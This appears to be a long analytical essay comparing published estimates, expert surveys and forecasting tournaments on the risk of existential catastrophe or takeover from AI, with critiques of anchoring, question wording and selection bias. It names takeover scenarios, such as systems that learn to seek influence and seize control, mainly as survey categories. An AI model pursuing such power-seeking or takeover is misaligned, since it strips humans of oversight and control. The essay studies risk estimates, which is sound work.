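| Person | Date | Outcome | Deadline or condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | By 2120 | 10% |
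| Ord | 2024 | The same | The same | Not moved far |
| MacAskill | 2019–20 | Existential catastrophe from any cause | This century | 1% |
| MacAskill | 2025 | AI takeover | None given | 1–40% |
| Rohin Shah | 2019–20 | Existential catastrophe from misaligned AI | With expected work by longtermists | 5% |
| Rohin Shah | Later in 2020 | The same | The same | 9% |
| Paul Christiano | 2019 | Share of the future's expected value lost through failure to align AI | None given | 10% |
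| Paul Christiano | 2023 | AI takeover | None given | 22% |
| Buck Shlegeris | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI | None given | 50% |
| Buck Shlegeris | 2023 | "AI coup" | None given | 25% |
| Buck Shlegeris | 2026 | AI takeover | Within ten years | 35% |
| Katja Grace | 2022 | AI destroys the world | None given | 7% |
| Katja Grace | 2023 | Bad future because AI agents with bad goals do the world's thinking | None given | 19% |
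| Stuart Armstrong | 2014 | Humanity does not survive | If superintelligence arrives | 33–50% |
| Stuart Armstrong | 2020 | AI ends humanity or permanently limits its potential | None given | 5–30% |
| Peter Wildeford | 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI | By 2100 | 22% |
| Peter Wildeford | 2025 | His own p(doom) | None given | 20–30% |

Only Shah's and Carlsmith's increases can be read directly from the table, because each estimated the same thing twice. Shah's estimate assuming no work by longtermists rose from 10% to about 15%, as he became more pessimistic about what would happen if AI progress came in a sudden jump. Carlsmith's rose from 5% to more than 10%. In *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, a December 2025 interview with Wiblin, Shah, by then in charge of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, still thought catastrophic misalignment was plausible but not the default outcome.

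MacAskill has almost certainly become more worried about AI. In 2019–20 he gave 1% to existential catastrophes of every kind, and his later range for AI takeover alone is 1% to 40%. The two estimates don't measure quite the same thing, since he thinks a future under AI control could still have some value. But he has also changed his mind about related questions. 80,000 Hours called one chapter of its March 2025 interview with him "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines and hinge of history". The hinge of history is the idea that people alive now have unusual influence over the long-term future.

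Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, is harder to place. His 2019 figure is a loss of value and his 2023 figure is the probability of an event. If a takeover would destroy a little under half of the future's value, both could express the same view:

22% × 45% ≈ 10%.

His recent statements are more alarmed. He had long expected AI to improve gradually and people to make it safe, but in September 2026, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. He had just joined OpenAI's board. "Meaningful risk" could mean 22% or twice that, so the statement shows that he has become more worried but gives little idea of how much.

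Shlegeris seems to have become less worried and then more so. His 35% for the next ten years is higher than the 25% he gave in 2023 without a deadline, so he has probably become more pessimistic since then, provided that he means the same by a coup and a takeover. Whether he is more pessimistic than in 2020 is unclear, because a 35% risk in one decade could be part of a total risk above or below 50%. He also said that he mostly agrees with his colleague Greenblatt about how many people would die in a takeover. With Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction, he would expect extinction from a takeover in the next ten years with a probability of

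35% × 25% ≈ 9%.

Greenblatt counts extinctions up to 300 years after the takeover. Shlegeris is less pessimistic about extinction than Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, September 2026) reported that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%.

Garfinkel, a critic of the classic arguments, had become less worried by 2020. He said his estimate had fallen by an order of magnitude, and gave a 0.1–1% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe within a century. In his later review of Carlsmith's report, he estimated a 0.4% chance by 2070.

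Armstrong's estimate also fell, but he may not have changed his mind, because his 2014 figures assume that superintelligence arrives and his 2020 range does not. If he gave superintelligence a 60% chance of arriving, a 50% risk under that assumption would be a 30% risk overall, which is the top of his 2020 range. Grace's rise from 7% to 19% could also come from a change in wording, since the later figure is for a bad future, which includes many outcomes in which the world is not destroyed. Wildeford's estimate has barely changed.

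More of these people have raised their estimates of the risk than lowered them. This is weak evidence of a general trend, because people who feel strongly about a danger are more likely to publish a second estimate, and several of the changes could come from defining the risk differently.

### How few numbers come with a derivation

Aird built his database partly because he thought longtermists had made too many strategic decisions without first collecting and criticising the available estimates. He combined numbers he had found with a list that three researchers had compiled for a paper on methods, according to CSER, the Cambridge centre where they presented their work. In the May 2020 version, estimates of existential risk from AI ranged from 0.05% to 50%.

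James Fodor gave the 0.05% estimate in a direct reply to Ord. He considered only one route to catastrophe, in which an unaligned AI establishes permanent dominance over humanity. He did not think anybody had enough information to make a sensible estimate, and gave a number mainly to show how far he disagreed. Shlegeris gave the 50% estimate, which is a thousand times higher, partly because he and Fodor were estimating different things.

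The conditions matter just as much when comparing one person's estimates. In 2019 the researcher Adam Gleave gave a 60–70% chance that AI would cause serious harm if nobody worked on safety, 30–40% with a typical amount of effort, and 10–20% in the best case. Quoting only one of these ranges could make him seem optimistic or pessimistic.

AI Impacts lists 25 estimates from 15 people. At least six of the 15 have broken their estimates into parts, but three of those six (Carlsmith, Soares and Lifland) used Carlsmith's premises. Fodor and Grace did their own calculations. Grace explained hers in the 2023 talk *Will AI end everything?*, which she meant mostly as a guide to thinking about the question. Listeners told her it made them feel able to work out an answer without deferring to anyone.

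Wildeford added up scenarios where Carlsmith had multiplied steps. He divided the rest of the century into 13 possible outcomes, of which five were catastrophes involving AI. He gave 13% to a rogue AI that takes over the world, 7% to a future in which AI broadly shares human values but people mistreat animals or digital minds on a catastrophic scale, and 4% to a takeover by a group of humans. A rogue AI that kills everyone got 1%, and a human takeover that ends in extinction got 0.2%:

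13% + 7% + 4% + 1% + 0.2% = 25.2%

He later lowered the total to 22%. Only 14 percentage points of the original sum came from rogue AI, so only that part is comparable with Carlsmith's figure. Multiplying steps can push an estimate down, and adding scenarios can push it up because people tend to give each new path to disaster at least a small probability.

A derivation shows where two people disagree, but it doesn't make the inputs reliable. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods*, a scholarly review of the ways researchers quantify existential risks, found that no method was best for every purpose. It also found that people in the field often cited numbers from poor applications of these methods when more careful estimates existed, and it recommended wider use of structured methods for questioning experts.

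### Anchoring, rounding and social pressure

People guessing an unfamiliar quantity tend to stay close to the first number they see, which psychologists call anchoring. In *Database of existential risk estimates* (2020), Aird guessed that most of his readers had seen the results of one informal survey from 2008. He believed the survey had influenced his own choice of career, though it reportedly had only 13 participants. He expected Ord's numbers to play the same role for perhaps another dozen years.

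Aird wrote that just learning Ord's views had moved his own quite significantly towards them, so he put a blank spreadsheet at the top of his post for readers to record their own estimates before seeing anyone else's. He also hoped that the effects of a wide variety of numbers on readers would partly cancel out. Aird still warns on the database's front page that many of the estimators had probably seen one another's figures or talked to one another at length.

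Shah anchored his later estimates on his own first one. He began with a 10% risk if longtermists did nothing, then supposed that they could halve it to 5%, a figure he described as even more made up than the 10%. When asked about the risk if they did a surprisingly large amount, he suggested 4%, or perhaps 3.3%, and added that all of these numbers were "very anchored on the initial 1 in 10 number".

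Ord's figure has also become a reference point. When Garfinkel gave his estimate of 0.1–1%, a reader inferred that his earlier estimate had been around 1–10%, close to Ord's. The reader proposed a rule of thumb of about 10% for people who accept the classic arguments and about 1% for people who don't but still expect AI to be powerful. Garfinkel replied that he naturally found those numbers reasonable, since they were roughly his own, but that the classic arguments might support a much higher figure. People who accept the classic arguments and adopt the rule would produce another estimate near 10% without re-examining those arguments.

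The forum post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* expresses more trust in Ord's numbers than in any forecasting platform or expert survey, but gives AI a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, five times Ord's figure. The post calls this estimate "poorly-thought-out" and endorses it only weakly.

People also prefer round numbers. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on existential risk, was fairly confident only that his estimate had two digits. He said 33% and 50% were the obvious choices and he would guess somewhere between them. Christiano said of his 2019 estimate, "I made up 10%", and warned that he would give different numbers if asked again. In one 2014 interview, Armstrong first implied a one in three chance that humanity would not survive AI, then revised it to one in two for a true superintelligence and 40% for AI in general.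 If someone who answers this way moves from 10% to 15%, the change probably means little.

People may also adjust their answers to suit their audience. Shah said that even 5% put him on the pessimistic side at Ord's institute in Oxford, while people who put the chance of catastrophe at about 50% called him an optimist. A researcher surrounded by either group might move towards its view, out of respect for its judgement or to avoid seeming careless or hysterical. Shah specified that his 5% was what he believed before taking other people's views into account. Few others say whether they have made this adjustment, so it can be hard to tell.

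Estimates by employees of AI companies can reach a much larger audience. Hubinger gave his figure while publicly supporting Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views. According to Axios, many people took Hubinger's statement for either a terrible public relations mistake or an attempt to market Anthropic through fear shortly before it sold shares. An employee who expects that reaction has a reason to keep quiet or choose a number that will cause less trouble, while critics suspect a motive to exaggerate. These possible motives don't show that Hubinger's estimate is wrong, but they make published numbers a less reliable guide to what people inside the companies believe.

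Axios also noted that a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand inside a laboratory for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, whereas hardly anyone would board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison is fair about the stakes, but engineers can estimate the risk of a crash from millions of earlier flights, and there is no similar record for superintelligence.

### Why nobody can check these numbers like a crash rate

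Ord's estimate of one in ten is a credence, a measure of how strongly he believes something. An airline's claim that one flight in a million crashes is about a frequency, and can be tested by counting crashes over enough flights. Ord's estimate can't be tested this way because humanity will go through this century only once, and either outcome would be compatible with 1%, 10% or 50%.

Survival would be some evidence for the lower estimates, but very little. Suppose that somebody in 2020 thought it equally likely that the right figure was 1% or 10%. If humanity reaches 2120 without a catastrophe, the evidence favours the lower figure by only 99 to 90, and the chance that it was right rises from 50% to

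0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90) ≈ 52%.

A catastrophe would favour the higher figure by ten to one, but there might be nobody left to notice.

Forecasters usually test credences in bulk. A person is well calibrated if things they call 10% likely happen about a tenth of the time. One of Aird's readers pointed out that Ord's list of risks is too short and too far in the future for this test. The only option is to test a person on other questions and hope that their skill carries over, but even a good record on elections and wars might be weak evidence of skill at predicting an event with no precedent. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who himself puts the risk at 10–20%, told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

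Aird still thought the numbers were better than words like "plausible", which can hide disagreements by a factor of a hundred. Rough numbers can be enough for some decisions. Ord pointed out in 2026 that even a 1% chance of extinction means about 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War, and he thought the effort to prevent it was far too small. Someone deciding whether the world should take the danger seriously may not need to know whether the risk is 1% or 10%, but choosing between AI safety and bed nets requires a more precise estimate. On the figures used earlier, and counting only present lives, AI safety is the better choice only if the risk is above about 0.3%, and Garfinkel's range includes values above and below that.

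The newest estimates are somewhat easier to test because their deadlines are closer. Suppose someone now gives equal weight to Shlegeris's 35% estimate of takeover risk and to a 1% estimate for the same ten years. If no takeover happens by 2036, the weight on Shlegeris's estimate should fall from 50% to about 40%.

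## Surveys of people who work on existential risk

An anonymous survey can collect estimates from people who would not publish them, and all respondents answer the same question. But the results still depend on whom the organisers ask, how they word the question, and who answers.

### From the Oxford conference to surveys of AI safety researchers

Participants at the Future of Humanity Institute's July 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks guessed the chance of various disasters before 2100. The conference covered topics from asteroids and pandemics to nuclear terrorism (Oxford Martin School, *Conference*), so many participants were probably not AI specialists. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported median estimates of 5% for human extinction caused by superintelligent AI, 5% for extinction caused by nanotechnology weapons, and 19% for extinction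 from any cause.

Participants also estimated the chance of disasters short of extinction. The median estimate for an engineered pandemic was 10% for at least a billion deaths and 2% for extinction. For superintelligent AI, both medians were 5%. The typical participant seems to have thought that an AI that killed a billion people would go on to kill everyone, whereas Greenblatt and MacAskill now think many people could survive a takeover.

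Sandberg and Bostrom advised treating the results with caution. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and gave no response rate. Aird thought most of his readers had seen this survey. If it had only 13 participants, as reported, the median is the seventh-highest guess.

By August 2020 there were enough AI safety and governance researchers to survey on their own. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, contacted 135 of them, and 75 replied (56%). Respondents supposed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated the chance that it had happened in each of these ways:

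- A single hostile system quickly became able to dominate the world.
- Training accidentally taught many systems to seek influence, and they took control once they were capable enough.
- AI systems pursued goals that were easy to measure instead of what people cared about, until humanity permanently lost some of its influence over the future.
- AI made a war between humans far more destructive.
- Somebody deliberately misused AI.

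The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each scenario, and 20% for anything else. Respondents disagreed strongly, though. Each scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent, and 64% of respondents gave at least three scenarios 10% or less. They also weren't confident in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (picked at random) to 6 (completely certain).

The first three scenarios involve misaligned AI, and the median respondent gave them a combined 50%. An estimate of the risk of AI takeover would therefore have covered only about half of what worried these researchers. Since joining the field, 69% of them had lowered their probability for the first scenario. Garfinkel's criticism of the "brain in a box" picture addressed much the same scenario, but Clarke and colleagues point out that respondents may have lowered their probability only because they came to think some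 other catastrophe would happen first.

The researchers also estimated the total risk of an existential catastrophe due to AI. The median estimate was 10% and the mean 23%. For the next fifty years, the median was 5% and the mean 12%. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* defined such a catastrophe as any that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One reader noticed that this would include a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AGI would have prevented had one been built in time. The organisers said they had intended to include such cases but should have told respondents so.

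In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university institutes, or who had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four people (38%) replied, and none of them named DeepMind as their employer.

Bensinger asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity had not done enough technical safety research. The median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%. He then asked how likely this was to happen because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted, and the median was 30% and the mean about 40%. Several respondents gave a higher probability for the second question because developers might ignore good safety research or apply it badly.

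Respondents could also interpret "drastically" in different ways. Bensinger would have counted losing 10% of the galaxies humanity could reach as drastic, whereas Ord reserves the term "existential catastrophe" for losing most of humanity's potential. One respondent was unsure whether to count a wonderful future that could have been far better, and chose a number in between.

Bensinger's median of 30% was three times the total in the survey by Clarke and colleagues, even though the Clarke survey used a broader definition and many respondents to the two surveys came from the same organisations. Part of the reason could be that MIRI's staff are unusually pessimistic. Their mean answer to the second question was 80%, compared with the 50% or so that one forum user had guessed for them in *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*. They made up five of the 27 people who named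 an employer in Bensinger's survey, and one of 43 in the other. But Bensinger's median was still 26% without MIRI's staff and those who named no employer.

The form of the question may have mattered more. Clarke and colleagues offered a list of probabilities that started at 0.0001% and had fourteen options below 10% but only two above 90%. Bensinger, whose own survey asked for a number without listing options, thought this made low answers look normal. His survey could have been biased toward high answers, because he had recently argued in public that the risk was high, and people who agreed with him may have been keener to reply.

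Aird was surprised that Bensinger's results were higher than most of the roughly 15 estimates in his database. People might avoid publishing their highest estimates, and one forum user admitted to giving lower probabilities in conversation to people who might find high ones off-putting. But Aird pointed out that earlier anonymous surveys had also produced lower estimates, so anonymity can't fully explain the difference.

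### The February 2026 summit survey

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small, invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field. Before the February 2026 summit, the organisers surveyed attendees, 59 of whom agreed to have their answers published. The organisers gave no response rate. They acknowledged that both the choice of whom to invite and the omission of people who withheld consent were sources of bias.

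| Question | Median | Mean | Middle half of answers | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% | 14–50% | 5–95% |
| Year by which AGI has a 50% chance of existing | 2033 | 2034 | 2031–2036 | 2027–2045 |
| Year by which AGI has a 25% chance of existing | 2030 | 2030 | 2028–2031 | 2026–2040 |

The mean risk is higher than the median because nine people gave 70% or more. The question did not mention AI, so the answers cover every cause. One respondent thought outright extinction would be hard to cause, and attributed most of the risk of it to indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

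Respondents also understood disempowerment differently. One did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone. Another put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of disempowerment, but added that disempowerment need not make the future bad. The 25% is therefore not an estimate of existential risk. If all of it were disempowerment, the existential risk would be 24% using Carlsmith's 95% chance that disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, or 10% using the 40% that his superforecasters gave.

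The organisers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not it was actually used to do them. On this definition, 73% of respondents gave AGI at least an even chance of arriving by 2035, and 22% gave it at least an even chance by 2030. Some said they chose later dates because the definition included manual work. One said their date would have been one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs.

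People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in expected AGI dates account for about 6% of the variation in those estimates.

### Where the attendees wanted more effort

The organisers then asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into each area, and scored the answers from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). AI-enabled human takeover averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. Work on better futures averaged +0.51. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14, almost entirely because of people who expected AGI after 2032. Those who expected it sooner leaned towards more work on misalignment.

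Respondents could also choose up to three types of work that they thought most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Technical AI safety research ranked tenth out of 14, chosen by only 15%.

These results don't show that the attendees thought misaligned AI was a minor danger, because the question was about changes to current spending. MacAskill estimates that AI safety already gets far more funding than the prevention of human takeovers. One respondent wrote that all the issues deserved much more support, so the answers mainly reflected which ones seemed most neglected.

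Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thought the question had confused people. Some might have voted for more of everything, assuming the field would grow. Others might have assumed a fixed budget, in which case more money for one danger would mean less for another. If so, the slightly negative score for misaligned AI is unsurprising.

MacAskill ran a smaller survey at the same summit and reported it in the discussion of Hutchinson's post. He asked attendees to rank nine areas for a highly capable person who could work productively on any of them, and 16 replied. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first and misaligned power-seeking AI second. Governance after AGI tied for third with AI's effects on how people reason and coordinate, and biological risks came fifth. AI character, AI wellbeing, acausal trade (cooperation between agents that cannot communicate) and space governance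 followed.

MacAskill warned that the sample was tiny and that those who filled in the form probably differed from those who didn't. Since both surveys drew on people at the same event, their agreement is weak evidence about people who weren't there.

### Whether the guest list decided the answers

Kulveit mainly objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared the outlook of a particular circle around effective altruism. He said the organisers had then given these people memos by some of the circle's most central members, polled them, and presented the results as the view of leaders in AI safety. He guessed that the circle represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject.

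An organiser replied that the first part of the charge was fair for an event about existential risk. Before answering, some attendees had also read the agenda and memos, which stressed AI-enabled human takeover. But the organiser thought many had probably answered before the full agenda came out, and that attendees' own votes soon decided which memos got the most attention. Comparing early and late answers would have tested this, but the organiser did not have the full data.

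If the 59 respondents represent 30% of the field, about 138 others are missing from the results. Adding only 29 people who put the risk at or below 14% would lower the median to 14%, and adding 29 who put it at or above 50% would raise it to 50%. So Kulveit's objection could matter a great deal if the missing people lean mostly one way.

It is not obvious that they do. Another commenter listed five groups outside the circle: people close to MIRI, campaigners for a pause, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study social and political dangers, and people close to Anthropic. An attendee thought about half of these groups had been decently represented. More people from MIRI or the pause campaign would probably raise the median, and more academics would probably lower it.

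The findings about resources differ in how well they hold up under the same test. The average preference for less work on misaligned AI takeover is not a solid result, because five more people answering "much more" would have made the average positive, and a few extra guests from MIRI might have been enough. The average preference for more work on AI-enabled human takeover is fairly solid for this part of the field, unless the memos produced it, because it would have taken about two dozen more people answering "much less" to make that average negative.

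Selection bias probably affects the estimated AGI dates too. The reader titotal pointed out that people who think AGI is far away have less reason to pursue a career in AI safety. Those who worry mostly about the harm AI does today often call themselves AI ethicists, and are unlikely to attend such a summit.

### Why the surveys do not show a trend

The headline numbers alone might suggest that opinion barely changed between Bensinger's survey in 2021 and the summit in 2026, but that the perceived risk more than doubled between the survey by Clarke and colleagues and the summit.

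| Survey | Asked | Answers | Outcome | Deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues, August 2020 | 135 | 75 | Existential catastrophe avoidable by handling AI differently | None | 10% | 23% |
| Bensinger, May 2021, first question | About 117 | 44 | Drastically worse future through too little technical safety research | None | 20% | 30% |
| Bensinger, May 2021, second question | About 117 | 44 | Drastically worse future because AI does not do what its deployers want | None | 30% | 40% |
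| Summit, February 2026 | Unknown | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% | 34% |

Neither conclusion is reliable, because the two earlier surveys, taken only nine months apart, differ by up to 20 percentage points, more than either differs from the summit survey. If the choice of respondents and wording can produce a gap that large within a year, it could easily hide a real change over five years or create the appearance of one.

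The summit question's deadline of 2100 should make its figure lower, but including every cause and counting disempowerment that does no lasting harm should make it higher. The respondents also differed, since Bensinger wrote to the staff of a few organisations and the summit gathered leaders from across the field.

### How ordinary members rank AI

The EA Survey, run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, comes closer to measuring a trend because it has included a similar question since 2015. Members of the movement rate how much priority effective altruists should give each cause, from no resources to top priority, but they do not estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

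Respondents to the EA Survey clearly favoured global health and poverty in 2015, but the priority they give AI has risen steadily since. In the 2022 survey, which about 3,000 people answered, AI ranked close behind global poverty and just ahead of biosecurity (Elsey and Moss 2024, *EA Survey*). Pedersen and Moss report in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* that about 70% of some 1,850 respondents considered AI a top or near-top priority, and about the same share said this of global health. AI was the top priority for 35% and global health for 30%.

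Different people answer each year, so AI could rise in the ranking without anybody changing their mind. For example, if members who cared most about poverty had left after the FTX collapse, those who remained would rate AI higher on average. But some members did change their minds. In Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 Cause Prioritization*, 42% of members had switched cause since joining, and 54% of those who switched, about 23% of all members, had moved towards the long-term future and existential risk.

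Support for longtermism did not grow as ratings of AI rose. In 2022, 46% of respondents agreed that effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good, and 37% disagreed. By 2024, average agreement had fallen very slightly. Members who accept longtermism still rate AI more highly than those who reject it, but the rise in AI's ratings since 2022 must have other causes. One may be that more people now expect AI to affect their own lives.

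More engaged members of the movement are also more concerned about AI. In 2022 it was the highest-rated cause among the most engaged members, while less engaged members gave much more weight to global poverty and climate change. In a supplementary survey of about 600 people that ended in January 2024, members would on average have given 23% of the movement's resources to AI and 30% to global health and development. People at a 2019 meeting of the movement's leaders had wanted a larger share for AI and a smaller one for global health.

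This pattern has at least two explanations. Members may become more worried as they learn more about the arguments, or people who are already worried may be more likely to get involved and become leaders. The surveys can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't follow the same people over time.

### How AI researchers compare

AI researchers outside the movement give lower estimates. Scott Alexander's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes Müller and Bostrom's 2012 to 2014 survey of 550 people with varying claims to expertise. Those in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while those in ordinary technical research put it at around 7%.

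The largest survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), received answers in autumn 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues. Their median probability of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment caused by AI was 5%, compared with the summit's 25%. The summit question also covered other causes, but Ord's estimates for those add up to only about 9%, so the broader question probably explains only part of the gap.

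Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of the AI researchers still gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Even among the 68% who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, almost half gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

The AI researchers' answers about timing varied greatly with the wording of the question. They gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but did not reach the same chance for every *occupation* until 2116. Grace and colleagues call this surprising because the two events are so similar. The summit's definition of AGI copies the wording about occupations almost exactly, but requires only 90% of jobs. The summit's median date of 2033 is therefore 14 years earlier than the AI researchers' date for tasks and 83 years earlier than their date for occupations.

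Critics thought the 2023 survey made AI researchers look too worried. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* notes that AI Impacts, which ran the survey, had received money from Open Philanthropy and other supporters of effective altruism. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that some required respondents to assume that somebody would build AI able to outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part but regretted it because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

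Grace answered that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that she had written one of the best critiques of the case for that risk. The funding does not show that the results are wrong, since the respondents did not work for AI Impacts or its donors. Dietterich's point about the assumption is stronger, because quoting such an answer without its condition overstates the risk.

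The low response rate is a bigger problem than the funding. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and about 14% took part. The share of invited researchers who put the risk at 5% or more could be anywhere from 7%, if every non-respondent would have put it lower, to 93%, if none would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone isn't enough to determine the true share. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who was invited but didn't respond, suspected that junior people and those keen to make their voices heard were more likely to reply. She also criticised AI Impacts for leaving out the main conferences on AI ethics.

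Dietterich doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risk carefully, and nobody had asked them to justify their numbers. He wanted funders to pay for research into each risk and benefit instead.

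## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels as an outside check

Forecasting tournaments partly address Dietterich's complaint that nobody had asked the survey respondents to justify their numbers. Organisers pay participants, ask for reasons as well as probabilities, and let people who disagree read one another's arguments. Tournaments also appealed to longtermists because most estimates of AI risk came from people who had already chosen to work on it, whereas superforecasters had earned their reputations by forecasting subjects such as elections and the price of gold.

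In 2022 a team led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose earlier research had identified the superforecasters, recruited people for a tournament on threats to humanity. Its advertisement, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for at least three hours a week over three or four months and offered between $2,000 and $10,000. MacAskill and Luke Muehlhauser endorsed the tournament. Muehlhauser said that Open Philanthropy had not funded it but that he expected to fund later work of this kind. Open Philanthropy later recommended a $75,000 prize for the published results, according to Good Ventures, and it paid for a follow-up study in 2023. The superforecasters in both projects gave estimates far below those of most longtermists, so the funding does not seem to have led them to agree with longtermists.

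The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament, and its research director, Ezra Karger, explained the purpose in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from people being annoyed by AI to human extinction, and his team spent about six months writing precise definitions. He wanted a baseline like the surveys of inflation expectations that economists have run since the 1960s, so that people in policy debates could at least say how far they disagreed with it.

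### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before the release of ChatGPT. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers next combined these into mixed teams, and finally each team read the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage and wrote more than five million words explaining them.

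The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for dates after 2030 they used *reciprocal scoring*. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest earned more. The table gives the median AI forecasts reported by Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and counted any fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction.

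| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts and the superforecasters both gave about a 0.004% chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes such as asteroids, for which there is a long record. They were also fairly close on what AI would be able to do. The experts' median year for an advanced AI system was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. They disagreed much more about the consequences. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2–3%.

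Some participants argued that AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill millions of people in remote places. Others replied that these people might die as a side effect, for example if AI systems fought one another. But AI could take over permanently even if people in remote places survived, and the tournament's questions covered only deaths. If Greenblatt is right that a quarter of takeovers would end in extinction, the AI experts' extinction estimate of 3% is compatible with a 12% risk of takeover, slightly above Ord's one in ten, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is compatible with a risk of about 1.5%.

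The superforecasters are a better outside check on the movement than the experts. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quoted its finding that about 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

The people who best predicted other participants' answers tended to give lower estimates of AI risk. Among the top fifth by this measure, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, though that group included only five experts. Nobody knows whether people who are good at predicting opinions are also good at predicting events as far off as 2100. The superforecasters scored higher than the experts only because they were better at predicting one another's answers, and they are a fairly small social group who often discuss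 forecasts together.

The way the organisers asked for the estimates might also have made them all too high. In a separate survey, members of the public gave answers about a million times lower when asked for the risk of extinction as odds ("one in …") than when asked for a percentage. An employee of the institute thought this affected tournament participants less, since most experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect would matter for an estimate of 0.38%.

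### Why the debate moved so few people

Participants could earn money by persuading others, but after four months hardly anyone had changed their mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that they were right, whereas ideal reasoners with the same evidence should have moved towards each other. They argue that people who reason this way have less reason to restrain themselves when the question is about 2100, because they will never be embarrassed by the answer. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried other people were.

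More charitably, the pattern of extreme long-range forecasts could come from people who think the danger begins with superintelligence, expect it in the 2040s, and therefore give unusual answers only for later dates. The errors about other people's views are harder to excuse, though they may show only that worried experts spend most of their time with one another.

Participants blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details by the time they came. He said he worked with about a dozen people, mostly anonymous, who left hasty notes. Another had wanted calls instead of comment threads. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the superforecasters who stayed had fewer experts to argue with.

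### What would change their minds

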